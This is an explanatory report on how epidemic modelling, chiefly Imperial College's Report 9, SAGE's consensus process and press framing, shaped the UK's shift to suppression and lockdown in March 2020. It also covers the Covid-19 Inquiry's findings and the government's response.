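At the SAGE meeting on the day Riley sent his paper, Ferguson asked the Number 10 officials in the room whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. Later that day he emailed Ben Warner, a Number 10 adviser, with the paper on timing and triggers attached. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Ferguson was very keen for the prime minister to see it, and that he would not have written if he had been satisfied that the government was getting his views through SAGE. Whitty testified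 that Vallance had passed them on accurately. Both could be right, because ministers may not believe a warning even when it is passed on accurately.

The email does not read like a demand for lockdown. Ferguson wrote that mass distancing and shutdowns "could be worse than the disease", and that nobody knew whether the country could sustain Chinese or Italian policies until a vaccine arrived. If Johnson and the cabinet understood what mitigation would mean and still wanted it, he would accept that as a rational decision. He thought the worst outcome would be for them to choose mitigation and then decide mid-crisis that its consequences were unacceptable, so if they found the numbers unacceptable, he wanted them to say so immediately.

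On 11 March members of the modelling committee debated mitigation and suppression by email, partly because of Riley's paper. The next day the government announced its move to the "delay" phase and asked people with symptoms to stay at home.

Ferguson says SAGE's meeting on 13 March was sometimes tense and heated, though little of this appears in the minutes. He asked NHS England's representatives whether hospitals could cope with the patient numbers in any of the mitigation scenarios, even if they added as many beds as they could. They said no. NHS staff had told him so informally before, but he had never heard them say it on the record. John Edmunds of the London School tried to table a paper on repeated lockdowns, an approach close to the on-and-off suppression in Report 9. SAGE advised that whole households should isolate as soon as possible when one member fell ill, and its minutes contain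 a warning that the NHS might need more intensive measures.

Johnson's staff became alarmed at the same time. Dominic Cummings, then his chief adviser, told MPs in May 2021 that the deputy cabinet secretary, Helen MacNamara, had come to Number 10 that evening to say there was no plan and the country was heading for disaster. He said that he and other advisers told Johnson the next day that he would have to change course. Cummings had fallen out with Johnson by then and had reasons to present himself well, but his timing is consistent with what Ferguson's team did next.

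### 14 to 16 March: the change of strategy

On 14 March the government asked Ferguson's team for slides for Vallance showing, in simple terms, how many hospital patients to expect under mitigation and under suppression. Ferguson sent them that day and believes that senior ministers saw them at a meeting the next morning. On 15 March he also emailed Whitty and Vallance about how strict the measures would need to be to keep intensive care within capacity, using results that later went into Report 9.

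The team wrote the paper between 12 and 15 March. SAGE and the government received it on 16 March, and the public could read it from 5 pm that day. Ferguson said its best-known sentence, that suppression was the only viable strategy, "reflected a decision which had already fundamentally been made the previous day".

On 16 March, SPI-M-O agreed in a consensus statement that isolating the sick and their households and distancing vulnerable people would very probably not stop critical care from being overwhelmed. It concluded that adding general distancing and school closures would probably control the epidemic if they stayed in force for a long time. SAGE, which also had Riley's paper and an updated version of Edmunds's, advised the government to bring in stricter measures quickly. Johnson announced the voluntary measures the same day.

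Ferguson gives two reasons for SAGE's change of advice. Its members accepted that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals, and knew that the government now regarded this as unacceptable. Early data from intensive care units also suggested that the epidemic was well ahead of where they had thought it was. On this account, ministers influenced the scientists' advice as well as following it.

### 17 to 23 March: past Report 9

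The policy kept tightening after 16 March, and Imperial's share of the advice shrank. Ferguson fell ill with Covid-19 on 17 March and joined the next two SAGE meetings by a poor audio link. At the meeting on 18 March his team supplied one of three modelling papers on school closures, and SPI-M-O and SPI-B each submitted a consensus paper. Ministers announced the closures that day. According to *SAGE discussion on London lockdown, 18 March 2020* (2020), the Cabinet Office was already asking for health and behavioural advice on tightening social distancing further, up to "lockdown".

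On 20 March, SPI-M-O estimated that infections were doubling every three to five days. Ferguson thought they were doubling about every four days, which would more than triple them in a week. At its meeting on 23 March, SAGE concluded that the epidemic was growing faster than it had expected and that the country, especially London, needed more measures. Imperial presented no new work there. Johnson gave the stay-at-home order that evening.

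The order of 23 March went further than anything in Report 9. It also responded to an epidemic that was further along and spreading faster than the team had assumed. With an R0 nearer 3, only the strictest package in the paper could have brought R below 1. If Report 9's assumptions had been right, the measures of 16 to 20 March might have been enough, and there would have been less reason for the order.

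### What the model added

Much of what alarmed people between 13 and 16 March came from outside the model. NHS England's statement about capacity came from people who ran hospitals. The Imperial team doubled its estimate of how many hospital patients would need intensive care only on 14 March, based on Italian reports and discussions with NHS staff. Hospital surveillance, which had barely begun, showed that the epidemic was further along than previously thought.

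Figures for intensive care capacity could not guide policy until someone estimated how many patients would arrive and how far each measure would reduce that number. CovidSim produced these estimates and compared the options by the shortfall in beds under each.

Ferguson concedes that a simpler program could have supported the main point equally well. His team later repeated the UK calculation with a compartmental model and got almost identical results. He says the conclusion that mitigation would fail would also have held with an infection fatality rate of 0.3%, a third of the figure in the paper. If the need for intensive care had fallen by the same proportion, the best mitigation would have required 20,000 beds at the peak instead of 60,000, when about 5,000 were available.

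Imperial's earlier work on the IFR probably mattered more than CovidSim did. The team first estimated the IFR on 10 February. Some members of SAGE and SPI-M-O questioned its reliability and whether they should depend on a single group. SAGE took until late February to accept 1% for planning and until 10 March to sign off the final assumptions. Nearly every later projection of deaths depended on that percentage. Little would have changed without Report 9, but the lack of a February estimate could have delayed the whole response, unless the London School, which later arrived at 0.5%, had produced its figure sooner.

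### Trigger, one analysis among several, or public announcement

The published version of Report 9 probably did not cause the government to abandon mitigation, although early press reports presented it as the trigger. The request for slides, the NHS's admission and the ministerial meeting all came before the report was published on 16 March. Imperial's results may well have helped ministers to make up their minds, however, because the slides and the email of 15 March contained the substance of Report 9 and reached decision-makers while they were deciding. But Ferguson only believes that ministers saw the slides, and he was not in the room, so his evidence cannot establish how much the slides influenced them compared with the news from the hospitals.

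Ferguson's own evidence instead suggests that Report 9 was one of several analyses that agreed. The London School obtained very similar results with another kind of model, Edmunds independently proposed repeated lockdowns, and Riley made the case against mitigation first. Ferguson has an interest in this account because critics had blamed him personally for the lockdown for three years, but the dated drafts and emails support it. The groups' work was not fully independent, because they shared planning assumptions from the meeting of 1 March.

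Agreement also does not prove that Imperial had no influence, because Report 9 could have contributed to a change that would have happened without it. At most, the agreement shows that the change did not depend on Report 9. By 13 March, NHS England, Riley, Edmunds and the surveillance data all pointed the same way, so ministers would very probably have abandoned mitigation within days without Report 9. How many days is a guess, but each day mattered because infections were doubling every four days.

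The dates best fit the view that Report 9 made public a change that was already under way. Ferguson says that the team wrote it that week because of growing public pressure on the advisers to publish their modelling, which the SAGE minutes for 13 March mention. He says its aim was mainly "pedagogical", to explain the difference between mitigation and suppression. Most of the mitigation results summarised work that SAGE had already seen. Readers outside government saw all of this at once, on the afternoon that policy changed, so it was natural for them to take the report for the cause.

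The evidence supports the three claims to different degrees. Policy did change on 16 March, but the measures were voluntary and had been agreed in principle the day before. The legal order followed a week later, in response to newer data. Officials already had the estimate of half a million deaths and the warning about hospitals. Some ministers may have grasped both only when they saw the slides, but that was before the paper was finished. Almost nothing in the record supports the claim that policy would not have changed without Report 9.

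### The Inquiry on timing

The Inquiry focused more on why ministers had not acted earlier than on which document prompted them to act. According to BBC News, Hallett found that containment had failed by 12 March and that experts did not know how widely the virus was spreading. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's summary says that by the next day it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than previously estimated and that the existing approach put health services at risk of collapse. The decisive information was therefore available three days before Report 9 was published.

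In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett concludes that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the voluntary measures of 16 March had been introduced earlier, when there were fewer cases. By the middle of March that chance had gone, and the remaining question was how quickly to impose a lockdown. Her other main conclusion, that the order should have come a week sooner, is about this later stage.

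Report 9 came out on 16 March, a week before the stay-at-home order of 23 March. Hallett's finding therefore implies that ministers had sufficient grounds for such an order before they could have read the finished paper.

Hallett says that the Inquiry does not advocate national lockdowns and that governments should avoid them if they can, by acting early. A columnist for UnHerd (2025), a British opinion website, wrote that the Inquiry's terms of reference and choice of witnesses had predetermined its conclusion, and complained that she had refused to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths. That objection concerns how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved, not the chronology.

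The UK Government published its response in March 2026. The failings it lists include slowness to respond and a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy "in a transparent, methodical way". The handling of the February simulations and the planning papers of early March is an example of both, because for about two weeks nobody with the power to decide treated the advice in them as a description of what was going to happen.

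## One model or several: how advisers weighed the evidence

The government's advisers had several analyses to go on when they gave up on mitigation, so their advice did not strictly depend on any single model. They could still have relied too heavily on one group of modellers, one type of model, or a consensus shaped mostly by one or two groups. Critics have made all of these complaints, often without distinguishing them.

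### Models, groups and types of model

In June 2020 Ferguson told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he had about 50 people working on Covid-19 with 10 to 15 models (*The science of Covid-19*, 2020, hearing transcript). His team kept those models consistent with one another, and the same people had chosen the data and decided how to interpret it, so agreement between the models was weak evidence that any of them was right. Ferguson thought it hard to separate a model from the group behind it. He said that groups usually disagreed because they had interpreted the data differently, not because their models worked differently.

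Several modelling groups can also leave out the same thing. The early British models came from work on influenza, which spreads heavily through schools, so modellers had included schools and left out care homes. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M-O, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that in the early stages none of the committee's core models explicitly represented care homes or hospitals. The groups could therefore have agreed with one another and still missed the places where lockdown later did least to stop the virus. Ferguson says that he and Edmunds stressed infection control in care homes at SAGE in February, and that Imperial added care homes to its main UK models from May, once it had the time and the data.

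An agreed statement can also depend on fewer groups than the size of the committee suggests. Ellen Brooks Pollock, a modeller at Bristol, told the Lords that perhaps seven groups and 40 models had contributed to the government's response by June. In February, according to the *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), only Imperial and the London School had well-developed models of Covid-19 transmission that SPI-M-O could use to estimate the effects of different measures. Ferguson mentions this in passing, while defending how those models treated the elderly, but it is good evidence for critics who think that two institutions led the early consensus.

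### How SPI-M-O reached agreement

SPI-M-O's work often began with a question from government. Until May 2020 most requests came from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, whose officials supported COBR, and after that from a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office. Modellers also brought analyses that nobody had asked for, as Riley did. Several groups would work on a question separately, compare and challenge one another's results at a meeting, and agree a statement for SAGE.

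Brooks Pollock gave the example of reopening schools. Four groups estimated the effect on R, using different data on who meets whom. Their values of R differed slightly, but they ranked the options in the same order, so the committee could be more confident in the ranking than in the exact values. Adam Kucharski of the London School described a similar check on estimates of R. Ideally, modellers would make separate estimates from cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and trust the answer if they matched. If one estimate differed from the others, they had to find out why.

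When estimates differed widely, the committee usually told the government that the answer was very uncertain. Sometimes the disagreement also led to the collection of new data. In the spring of 2020 the Office for National Statistics started testing a sample of households for the virus, partly because the modellers could not say how many people in the country had it.

Advisers presented one agreed view because Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had recommended in 2010 that ministers should receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". A consensus in this sense is a central view with the uncertainty around it, which Angela McLean of SPI-M-O distinguishes from a compromise. Hallett reports Medley's estimate that reaching a consensus took "at most two calendar days", and she thinks the delay was worthwhile.

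SAGE's minutes often failed to convey uncertainty. They only occasionally graded a conclusion as high or low confidence, and Whitty now thinks the committee should have done so from the beginning. They also left out minority opinions. On 13 March they recorded that SAGE was "unanimous" that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Three days later, Report 9 called suppression the only viable strategy. Ferguson, who took part in both, sees no contradiction. Report 9 expected further peaks and modelled ways of managing them, and "viable" meant that the policy would keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, which by then was the government's stated goal. But an official who read only the minutes could easily have concluded from the agreement about a second peak that SAGE also agreed suppression was the wrong policy.

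### Waiting for a second estimate

Medley's two days were the time it took to agree on a statement once the groups had their results. Waiting for a second group's result could take much longer. Imperial published its first estimate of the infection fatality ratio on 11 February, but SPI-M-O did not include estimates of the ratio in a consensus statement until after 1 March, at least 19 days later. Ferguson blames the delay on the "conservatism" of SPI-M-O and SAGE, which wanted comparable figures from several independent groups.

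One reason was that Imperial's estimate of the fatality rate depended on tests of a few planeloads of passengers. Woolhouse also remembered that early estimates for swine flu in 2009 had been far too high, and feared that scientists were about to exaggerate again. Johan Giesecke, a former state epidemiologist of Sweden, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in June 2020 that "we almost always overestimate the severity of a new disease". The London School eventually provided a check by pooling other data, and Kucharski says the two groups independently arrived at estimates of between 0.5% and 1%.

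The wait was nonetheless harmful, because an epidemic that doubles every four or five days grows 14-fold to 27-fold in 19 days. The lack of agreement was one reason for doubt, but it does not explain all of the delay, because officials went on treating the death toll as unlikely even after SAGE had accepted Imperial's figure.

Even before Imperial's estimate, a simple calculation pointed to a very large number of deaths. On 25 January, Woolhouse wrote to Ferguson and Farrar using two World Health Organization figures, an R0 of 2 and a case fatality rate of 4%. He concluded that almost half the UK population might catch the virus within a year or so, that the national death rate would at least double, and that the health system would be completely overwhelmed. He added that his undergraduates could do the sum with a pocket calculator. Half of 66 million people multiplied by 4% is about 1.3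 million deaths, roughly twice the number of UK deaths in a normal year. The 4% rate was much too high because it left out mild infections, but a rate of 1% still gives about 330,000 deaths.

Ferguson replied within about an hour that he fully agreed, and that he and Farrar had told Vallance and Whitty the same thing the night before. Four days later, Whitty told ministers at COBR that the reasonable worst case, which he compared to the one for pandemic influenza, had a 10% chance of happening. SAGE had not agreed that figure, and Woolhouse does not know where it came from. He refused to put a number on the risk himself, but told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had been "100% confident the government should be paying attention".

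He was applying a lower standard of proof than the committees, but to a smaller decision. A government needs strong evidence before it closes the country's schools, but much less before it orders tests or asks hospitals how many patients they could take. Ferguson says that nobody formally compared the harm from over-reacting with the harm from under-reacting in the early months, and that his own centre did not have the staff to do it. Without that comparison, the committees had no agreed way to decide how much evidence was enough, and the natural default was to wait for confirmation, as scientists normally do. They could have passed on Imperial's estimate in mid-February with a note that it came from one group and that confidence was low. Ministers would then have had the number sooner and known how little evidence supported it.

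### Too few voices

Other members of SPI-M-O complained that the advice depended on too few people. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, told the Inquiry that epidemiologists from Imperial and the London School dominated the committee, which "led to advice being less robust than it could have been". Thomas House of the University of Manchester, in remarks that Ferguson was asked to answer, called Imperial "overwhelmingly dominant" throughout the pandemic and said it controlled publication, funding and data. He also said that modellers had presented the government with "multiple serious errors".

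Ferguson denies it. He says his centre is large but no more dominant than other publicly funded research centres are in their own fields, and that no other country drew on as many modelling groups as the UK did. Every group could publish its own reports, and outside reviewers decided on most grants. Most of the data his team used in the early weeks was public, and House never asked him for any. House did not name the errors, but Ferguson guesses he meant how fast the epidemic was growing before 16 March. Ferguson now thinks infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days. He says this was within the range Report 9 explored, though its central case assumed five days.

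House has a stronger point about hospital data. On 16 March, Ferguson asked for SPI-M to have access to the NHS's daily situation reports, and the deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, agreed. Imperial received them from that day, and Ferguson believes the London School did too. Some other groups had to wait, and he says that NHS England and the committee's secretariat would have to explain why. In the week when estimates of the doubling time mattered most, the two groups that already led the field could therefore see hospital figures that some of their colleagues could not, though this is not evidence that Imperial controlled the data.

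Money had a similar effect. Most advisers worked unpaid on top of their university jobs, so a centre with dozens of staff could answer an urgent request more easily than a lecturer with a few students. Vallance also acknowledged a tendency to invite scientists who were already known. These conditions could make Imperial dominant even if nobody intended it.

Woolhouse's main complaint was about consensus, and it would have applied even if many groups had contributed equally. He argued that reporting only one view gives ministers too few options and steers them towards one policy. His example was "cocooning", which meant protecting frail people by using testing and other precautions to make sure their carers did not have the virus. He says that SPI-M-O examined only a caricature of the proposal, and that SAGE rejected it along with the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter of October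 2020 that called for younger people to resume normal life while society protected the vulnerable.

Ferguson's team had modelled something similar in April 2020 and found that even if shielding was more than 80% effective, letting people under about 45 live normally would still overwhelm hospitals, because too much infection would spread from the young to the old. That is a strong argument against relaxing the rules for the young, but it does not quite answer Woolhouse, who says he always wanted measures to cut transmission in the whole population, with cocooning as an extra layer. Ferguson and Woolhouse were partly arguing about different policies, and a written record of minority views would have made this easier to see.

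Woolhouse admits that he is most sensitive about consensus where it excluded his own opinion. He did support the first lockdown on 23 March, and says he was persuaded by how fast hospital admissions and deaths were doubling, not by the output of any model.

### Behavioural fatigue

Ministers also received advice about how people would behave, and it is still unclear where some of it came from. "Behavioural fatigue" was the idea that people would tire of restrictions, so imposing them too early would lose public cooperation when it was most needed. The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* names Whitty as one of those who spread the idea, at the press conference of 12 March. Robert West, a psychologist on SPI-B, said that the term "certainly didn't come from SPI-B" and does not appear in the behavioural science literature. Ferguson told the Lords that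 some SAGE members believed in fatigue, but that he did not and that no modeller had ever included it in a model.

A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) attributes the government's initial delay to this fear. The witness connects the fear with "nudge", a policy approach that treats people's reasoning as flawed and steers their behaviour by changing the choices around them. It is hard to say how much difference the idea made, because SAGE had another reason to wait, the danger of a second peak in winter. Hallett found that the Cabinet Office and Number 10 had their own behavioural teams alongside SPI-B, which left nobody clearly accountable for such advice.

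People complied with the restrictions better than the modellers had assumed, and may even have changed their behaviour before the government ordered them to. Google's data on mobile phone movements, which became available later in 2020, showed that time spent away from residential areas fell steeply in the week before 23 March and did not fall further after that. Woolhouse infers that the previous week's measures and people's own caution may already have achieved most of the reduction in contact. He does not blame the decision-makers, because they could not see this at the time. Hospital admissions reflected infections from about ten days earlier, and deaths could lag infections by three weeks.

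### The missing half of the calculation

The government had no equivalent of SAGE for economics. The Treasury was the main source of economic advice, and its chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the Inquiry that it estimated the effects of particular measures, such as how school closures would stop parents working. It never estimated how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. An uncontrolled epidemic would also have damaged the economy, as sick people stopped working and frightened people stopped going out. Treasury officials thought they could not produce a credible comparison.

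In September 2020 a briefing paper advised the chancellor to "push back strongly" against a short "circuit breaker" lockdown and described its economic effects as "catastrophic". It included no analysis of what would happen if the government decided against the lockdown. The next month, Johnson wrote: "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June, but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise.

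Economic costs were missing, and Woolhouse could also find nobody modelling the harm that lockdown would do to schooling, mental health or access to medical care. In April 2020 he wrote that scientific advice was "driven far too much by epidemiology", and in June he told MPs that during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa the damage to other health services had been worse than the disease. He thought someone had to model these harms, but did not want it to be SPI-M-O, because it did its own job well. He also found it extraordinary that the government never asked the modellers how to avoid a lockdown.

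His argument means that ministers compared a number of deaths and hospital beds with a cost that nobody had quantified. It does not establish that the lockdown of March 2020 was a mistake, since nobody knows how the full calculation would have come out.

### "Following the science"

Ministers told the public they were "following the science", using some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Whitty considers the phrase a misunderstanding, because political leaders were also weighing economic, social and operational questions, as he thinks they should have. Vallance says that it "elided the advice with the policy". Alex Thomas, the Inquiry's expert on political decision-making, suggested that ministers used it as a "shield" for unpopular decisions.

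Some politicians and officials defend the phrase. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said it did not put too much responsibility on scientists, because they offered advice and politicians then decided. He described the formal arrangement correctly, but the government did not publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May and published no comparable economic advice. Someone who heard the phrase in April therefore could not tell which advice ministers had followed or what else they had considered.

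It also hid how little SAGE knew about the government's objectives throughout 2020. Ferguson says that by late February he sensed that the government was partly relying on SAGE to tell it which policy was best, which SAGE could not do without knowing what the policy was supposed to achieve. British plans had never aimed to keep demand within the capacity of the NHS, and the sometimes unstated assumption was that doctors would ration care severely. Ferguson thinks that if ministers had told SAGE at the start that overwhelmed hospitals were unacceptable, its members might have settled on suppression a little faster. John Edmunds similarly says that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he did not know whether such measures were politically acceptable.

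Ministers were waiting for the scientists to tell them what to do, but the scientists first needed ministers to decide how many deaths and how much disruption the country would accept. In the meantime, Vallance and Whitty had to balance objectives that nobody had written down. Other advisers heard little about what happened to their work. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said that it often seemed to "disappear into a black hole".

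Ministers did not always seek scientific advice or understand it. Ferguson says that the government failed to consult SAGE on two important schemes, the Covid alert levels of May 2020 and the local tiers of October. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times", which had been the basis of the case for acting quickly in March.

### The Inquiry's findings and the government's response

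Hallett concluded that SAGE had worked well and did not need fundamental change, and she defended its use of consensus. Van-Tam argued that if Vallance and Whitty had given Johnson a range of competing opinions, he would have asked them which one to believe and ended up relying on one person's view. Whitty pointed out that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed ministers in person, and that officials who observed SAGE heard the whole debate. Hallett accepted this only in part, because the briefings helped only people who were in the room or saw a record, and it was not clear that observers felt able to challenge the minutes.

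She therefore wanted future minutes to record how confident the group was and what caused any uncertainty, and to give ministers a range of options. Her formal recommendations included a register of experts, refreshed through open calls for applications; prompt publication of scientific, economic and social advice; and payment for advisers who must take time away from their main jobs. The register and the payments would make it easier for people outside the largest centres to take part.

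The UK Government broadly agreed in March 2026. It already keeps a register of experts and during 2026 will revise how it selects them, but it calls open applications a longer-term ambition because they could produce more names than officials could use in a crisis. By 2027 it will review the terms on which advisers serve and write guidance on compensating their employers. It will try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, although ministers could still withhold advice if they thought releasing it would do harm. In its answer on publication, it makes no specific commitment about economic analysis.

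Hallett's 19 formal recommendations did not include her proposals on confidence ratings and menus of options, or her call for the Treasury to be ready to model the economic effects of acting and of not acting. The government concentrated on the 19 in its response and said it had passed the report's other findings to policy teams "for consideration".

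## Framing: how newspapers presented the models

SAGE's minutes were still unpublished in early 2020, so most people learned about the models from journalists. Between January and March, British newspapers presented the models first as rough guesses about a foreign disease, then as a reason to wait, and finally as a reason to shut the country down. The same few scientists produced much of the modelling throughout.

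### Framing, error and bias

In media research, framing an issue means emphasising some parts of it and leaving others out, so that readers see a particular problem and remedy. According to *UK national newspapers’ representation of cancer patients and their care* (2024), a study of pandemic coverage, researchers can recognise a frame by its keywords, stereotyped images, sources and emotional tone, and by the facts and judgements that repeatedly appear together.

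A newspaper's framing can mislead even when every statement is true. For example, three newspapers could correctly print Report 9's figure of about 250,000 deaths under mitigation, but one might present it as a warning that came just in time, another as proof that ministers had planned for a catastrophe, and the third as a guess from an old influenza program.

Ferguson counts 15 corrections that the Telegraph made to articles criticising "Imperial" modelling after the college had pointed out mistakes. These may be a sign that the paper's coverage as a whole was biased, but they cannot prove it, because Imperial had little reason to complain about mistakes in its own favour.

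Ferguson also says that some newspapers picked the highest number on any graph and called it a prediction. Choosing which number to report is a matter of framing, but it is an error to call a scenario a prediction.

### Eight newspapers over three months

The most detailed study of how the press presented the models is *Domesticating models* (Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2022), by four researchers at the University of Edinburgh. It compares two frames. The media frame was how newspapers described the problem of Covid-19 and the part models should play in solving it. The policy frame was how the government and its advisers used models to describe both. The researchers counted the modellers on the government's committees as part of the policy frame.

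Researchers searched a news database for articles about Covid-19 and modelling published between 1 January and 31 March 2020. The search covered The Guardian, The Times, The Telegraph, The Sun, the Mirror, the Daily Mail and two Scottish titles, the Daily Record and The Herald. It returned 3,687 articles, but most were duplicates or used the word "model" in another sense, which left 111. Because the database was incomplete, the researchers also looked for other pieces by journalists interested in the subject. They kept articles that explained modelling at some length, linked policy to it, discussed the modellers' role or drew conclusions from their results.

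They divided the three months into four periods: speculation (January and February), prevarication (1 to 12 March), crisis (13 to 16 March) and domestication (the rest of March). By domestication they mean that newspapers came to treat modelling as a normal, trusted guide and adopted its vocabulary. They support each period with quotations but do not count how many articles used each frame, so readers have to trust that the quotations are typical.

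### Calm reports of very large numbers

Modellers first appeared in the coverage on 17 January, when The Guardian reported Imperial's estimate that Wuhan had between 190 and more than 4,000 cases. In the following weeks journalists often used modelling to reassure readers. On 10 February Anne Gulland wrote in the Telegraph that a reported death rate of 20% was far too high because Chinese hospitals were testing only the sickest patients.

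Five days later Chris Smyth, health editor of The Times, described the government's reasonable worst case, in which hundreds of thousands of people would die and doctors would have to make "hard choices" about who received intensive care. But he also wrote that the death rate would be lower than many feared, since only 1% to 4% of infected people would need hospital treatment. On 17 February the paper reported John Edmunds of the London School as saying the government was working on the theory that up to 33 million people could be infected, although not all would become seriously ill.

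Multiplying the figures in the two reports gives between 330,000 and 1.3 million hospital patients. By late February the modelling committee's worst case was 520,000 deaths. Newspapers repeated such figures, often without comment. Engelmann and colleagues call this "insouciance" and attribute it to journalists still framing the epidemic as something happening elsewhere and the worst case as a theoretical upper limit.

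The scientists had helped to set that tone. On 12 February Ferguson discussed his team's first estimate of the infection fatality ratio on the BBC's *Today* programme. He avoided saying that Britain might see half a million deaths, for fear of sounding alarmist, and the interviewer did the calculation instead (up to 80% of people infected, of whom 1% would die). Whitty was interviewed afterwards and was more cautious. The two men talked later, and Ferguson knew he had made Whitty's interview harder.

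On 3 March Whitty, the chief medical officer, mentioned the 80% infection figure himself at a Downing Street press conference. According to Reuters' *Johnson listened to his scientists but was slow to sound the alarm*, he added that the number infected would probably be "a lot lower" and that any total was "largely speculative". A reporter who wrote calmly about half a million deaths that week was following Whitty's lead. Edmunds told Reuters that scientists worried about panicking people unnecessarily.

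### "The right time"

In early March, newspapers went from asking whether the virus would spread in Britain to asking when. The government said it would introduce each measure when it would do the most good, and on 12 March it said its decisions rested on "careful modelling". Johnson (2020), in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, told reporters that day that the effort to contain the disease had gained valuable time.

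Most newspapers accepted the argument, even when they reported scientists' doubts. The Daily Record warned on 9 March that self-isolation could keep millions off work "with minor colds and sniffles", but supported stricter measures when the time was right. The Guardian published a glossary on 11 March that explained the "delay" phase as a way of buying time for hospitals and drug trials. It also quoted two Edinburgh modellers on a Southampton study based on Chinese data. Mark Woolhouse thought the study left it unclear what should happen next, and Rowland Kao doubted how far its results applied to the UK.

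Engelmann and colleagues call this period "prevarication", which is itself framing, because the word implies evasion. The modellers who advised waiting believed their advice, and it was correct for a government that wanted to mitigate the epidemic. Journalists could not have checked the reasoning, however, because the government had published none of the modelling.

In a paper of 4 March, the behavioural scientists on SPI-B warned that news of other countries' measures would shape what the British public expected, and that the government might have to explain clearly why it was not doing the same.

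### The demand to see the models

Italy put its whole population under lockdown on 9 March. On 12 March the British government asked only people with symptoms to stay at home. Two days later The Times reported that opposition politicians were asking why Britain was out of line with other countries, and the Telegraph reported that many scientists were surprised. Juliet Samuel, a Telegraph columnist, accepted that managing an epidemic was a matter of timing, but wrote that the government would have to change course very fast if its assumptions began to "look dodgy".

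Journalists now doubted the science as well as the policy. Also on 14 March, The Times printed a letter in which public health experts led by Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, called on the government to share the evidence, data and models behind its decisions. Jonathan Ashworth, Labour's health spokesman, wanted outside experts to review them. Smyth reported Vallance's view that a lockdown would eventually cause more deaths because the virus would return later in the year, and noted that the government had not published the figures supporting this view. The Guardian printed several readers' letters that also called for the government to publish its evidence.

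The press did not write Report 9's conclusion, but this pressure helped to bring about its publication.

### The herd immunity row

A population has herd immunity when enough people are immune to stop the virus spreading widely, which also protects people who are not immune. On 13 March Vallance told interviewers that the aim was to "reduce the peak, broaden the peak, not suppress it completely". He added that most people would have a mild illness and that the population would build up "some kind of herd immunity".

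Many people took this to mean that the government wanted them to catch the virus. William Hanage, an epidemiologist at Harvard, wrote in The Guardian that his American colleagues had thought reports of the British policy were satire. Health Secretary Matt Hancock insisted that herd immunity was "not our policy" and "not our goal". In an editorial on 16 March, The Times called this a relief but complained of a lack of coherence. Saloni Dattani's *The scientific case against herd immunity* (2020) went online at UnHerd at 12:30 a.m. on 17 March, hours after the policy had changed, but still criticised the measures of 12 March for falling well short of other countries'.

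Hancock's denial and the newspapers' suspicion could both be right. A mitigated epidemic ends only when enough people have become immune, so immunity was a consequence of the plan whether or not anybody wanted it. At a briefing on 16 March, Azra Ghani, an Imperial epidemiologist and co-author of Report 9, told reporters: "We were expecting herd immunity to build." According to ZME Science's *The UK is realizing its initial coronavirus plan might be a disaster*, she said the team now realised that the country could not cope with that.

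Sweden had the same argument at the same time. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* (2025), a study of Swedish projections, traces it to a Facebook post of 13 March by Annika Linde, a former state epidemiologist. She claimed the public health agency meant to let the virus spread among healthy people until about 60% had caught it. Her successor, Anders Tegnell, denied this to the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, but said the agency wanted a "calm and careful spread" that would not overwhelm hospitals. Vallance had described much the same aim. The confusion seems to arise because mitigation is hard to explain without sounding as if infection is the purpose.

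Zenone, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing natural herd immunity media discourse in the United Kingdom*, examined 400 British articles published between 11 March 2020 and the end of January 2021 that focused on herd immunity and quoted somebody about it. Of these, 195 quoted somebody in favour of it as a workable approach and 301 quoted somebody against it, with many quoting both. Of 160 relevant statements by government officials, 124 were in favour, compared with 99 of 296 by academics and four of 110 by people in public health and medicine. The researchers criticise the newspapers for false balance, which means presenting a weakly supported view as equal to a well-supported one.

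Zenone and colleagues counted how often a view appeared in print, not how many people held it. Across four questions they recorded 1,243 statements from only 148 people and groups, so newspapers must have reprinted many of the same remarks. They also class Vallance's words of 13 March as advocacy of herd immunity, the reading Hancock rejected. Newspapers quoting Vallance repeatedly could account for much of the apparent government support for herd immunity.

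### Two briefings on 16 March

Johnson announced the new measures on the afternoon of 16 March, at the first of the daily press conferences. In *PM statement on coronavirus*, Johnson (2020) said that "according to SAGE" the country seemed to be approaching the fast part of the upward curve and that cases could double every five or six days without drastic action. He did not mention Imperial, a model or any number of deaths, and he presented the measures as part of the existing plan to delay and flatten the peak.

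Two miles away, a second group of journalists watched the statement on a live stream at the Science Media Centre, a press office that puts reporters in touch with scientists. Ferguson and Ghani then presented their results in person, and Imperial put the paper on its website at 5 pm. Within an hour or so, reporters had received an announcement with almost no explanation and a detailed paper that appeared to explain it.

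Scientists outside the government encouraged journalists to link Report 9 to the government's measures. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis Report 9*, Stephen Griffin of the University of Leeds called the paper one of the key studies behind the measures. Michael Head of Southampton said it was "clearly informing UK policy". Neither had more access to SAGE's papers than the journalists did. Head and Tim Colbourn of University College London asked to see the rest of the evidence, which would have shown how much else the advisers had considered.

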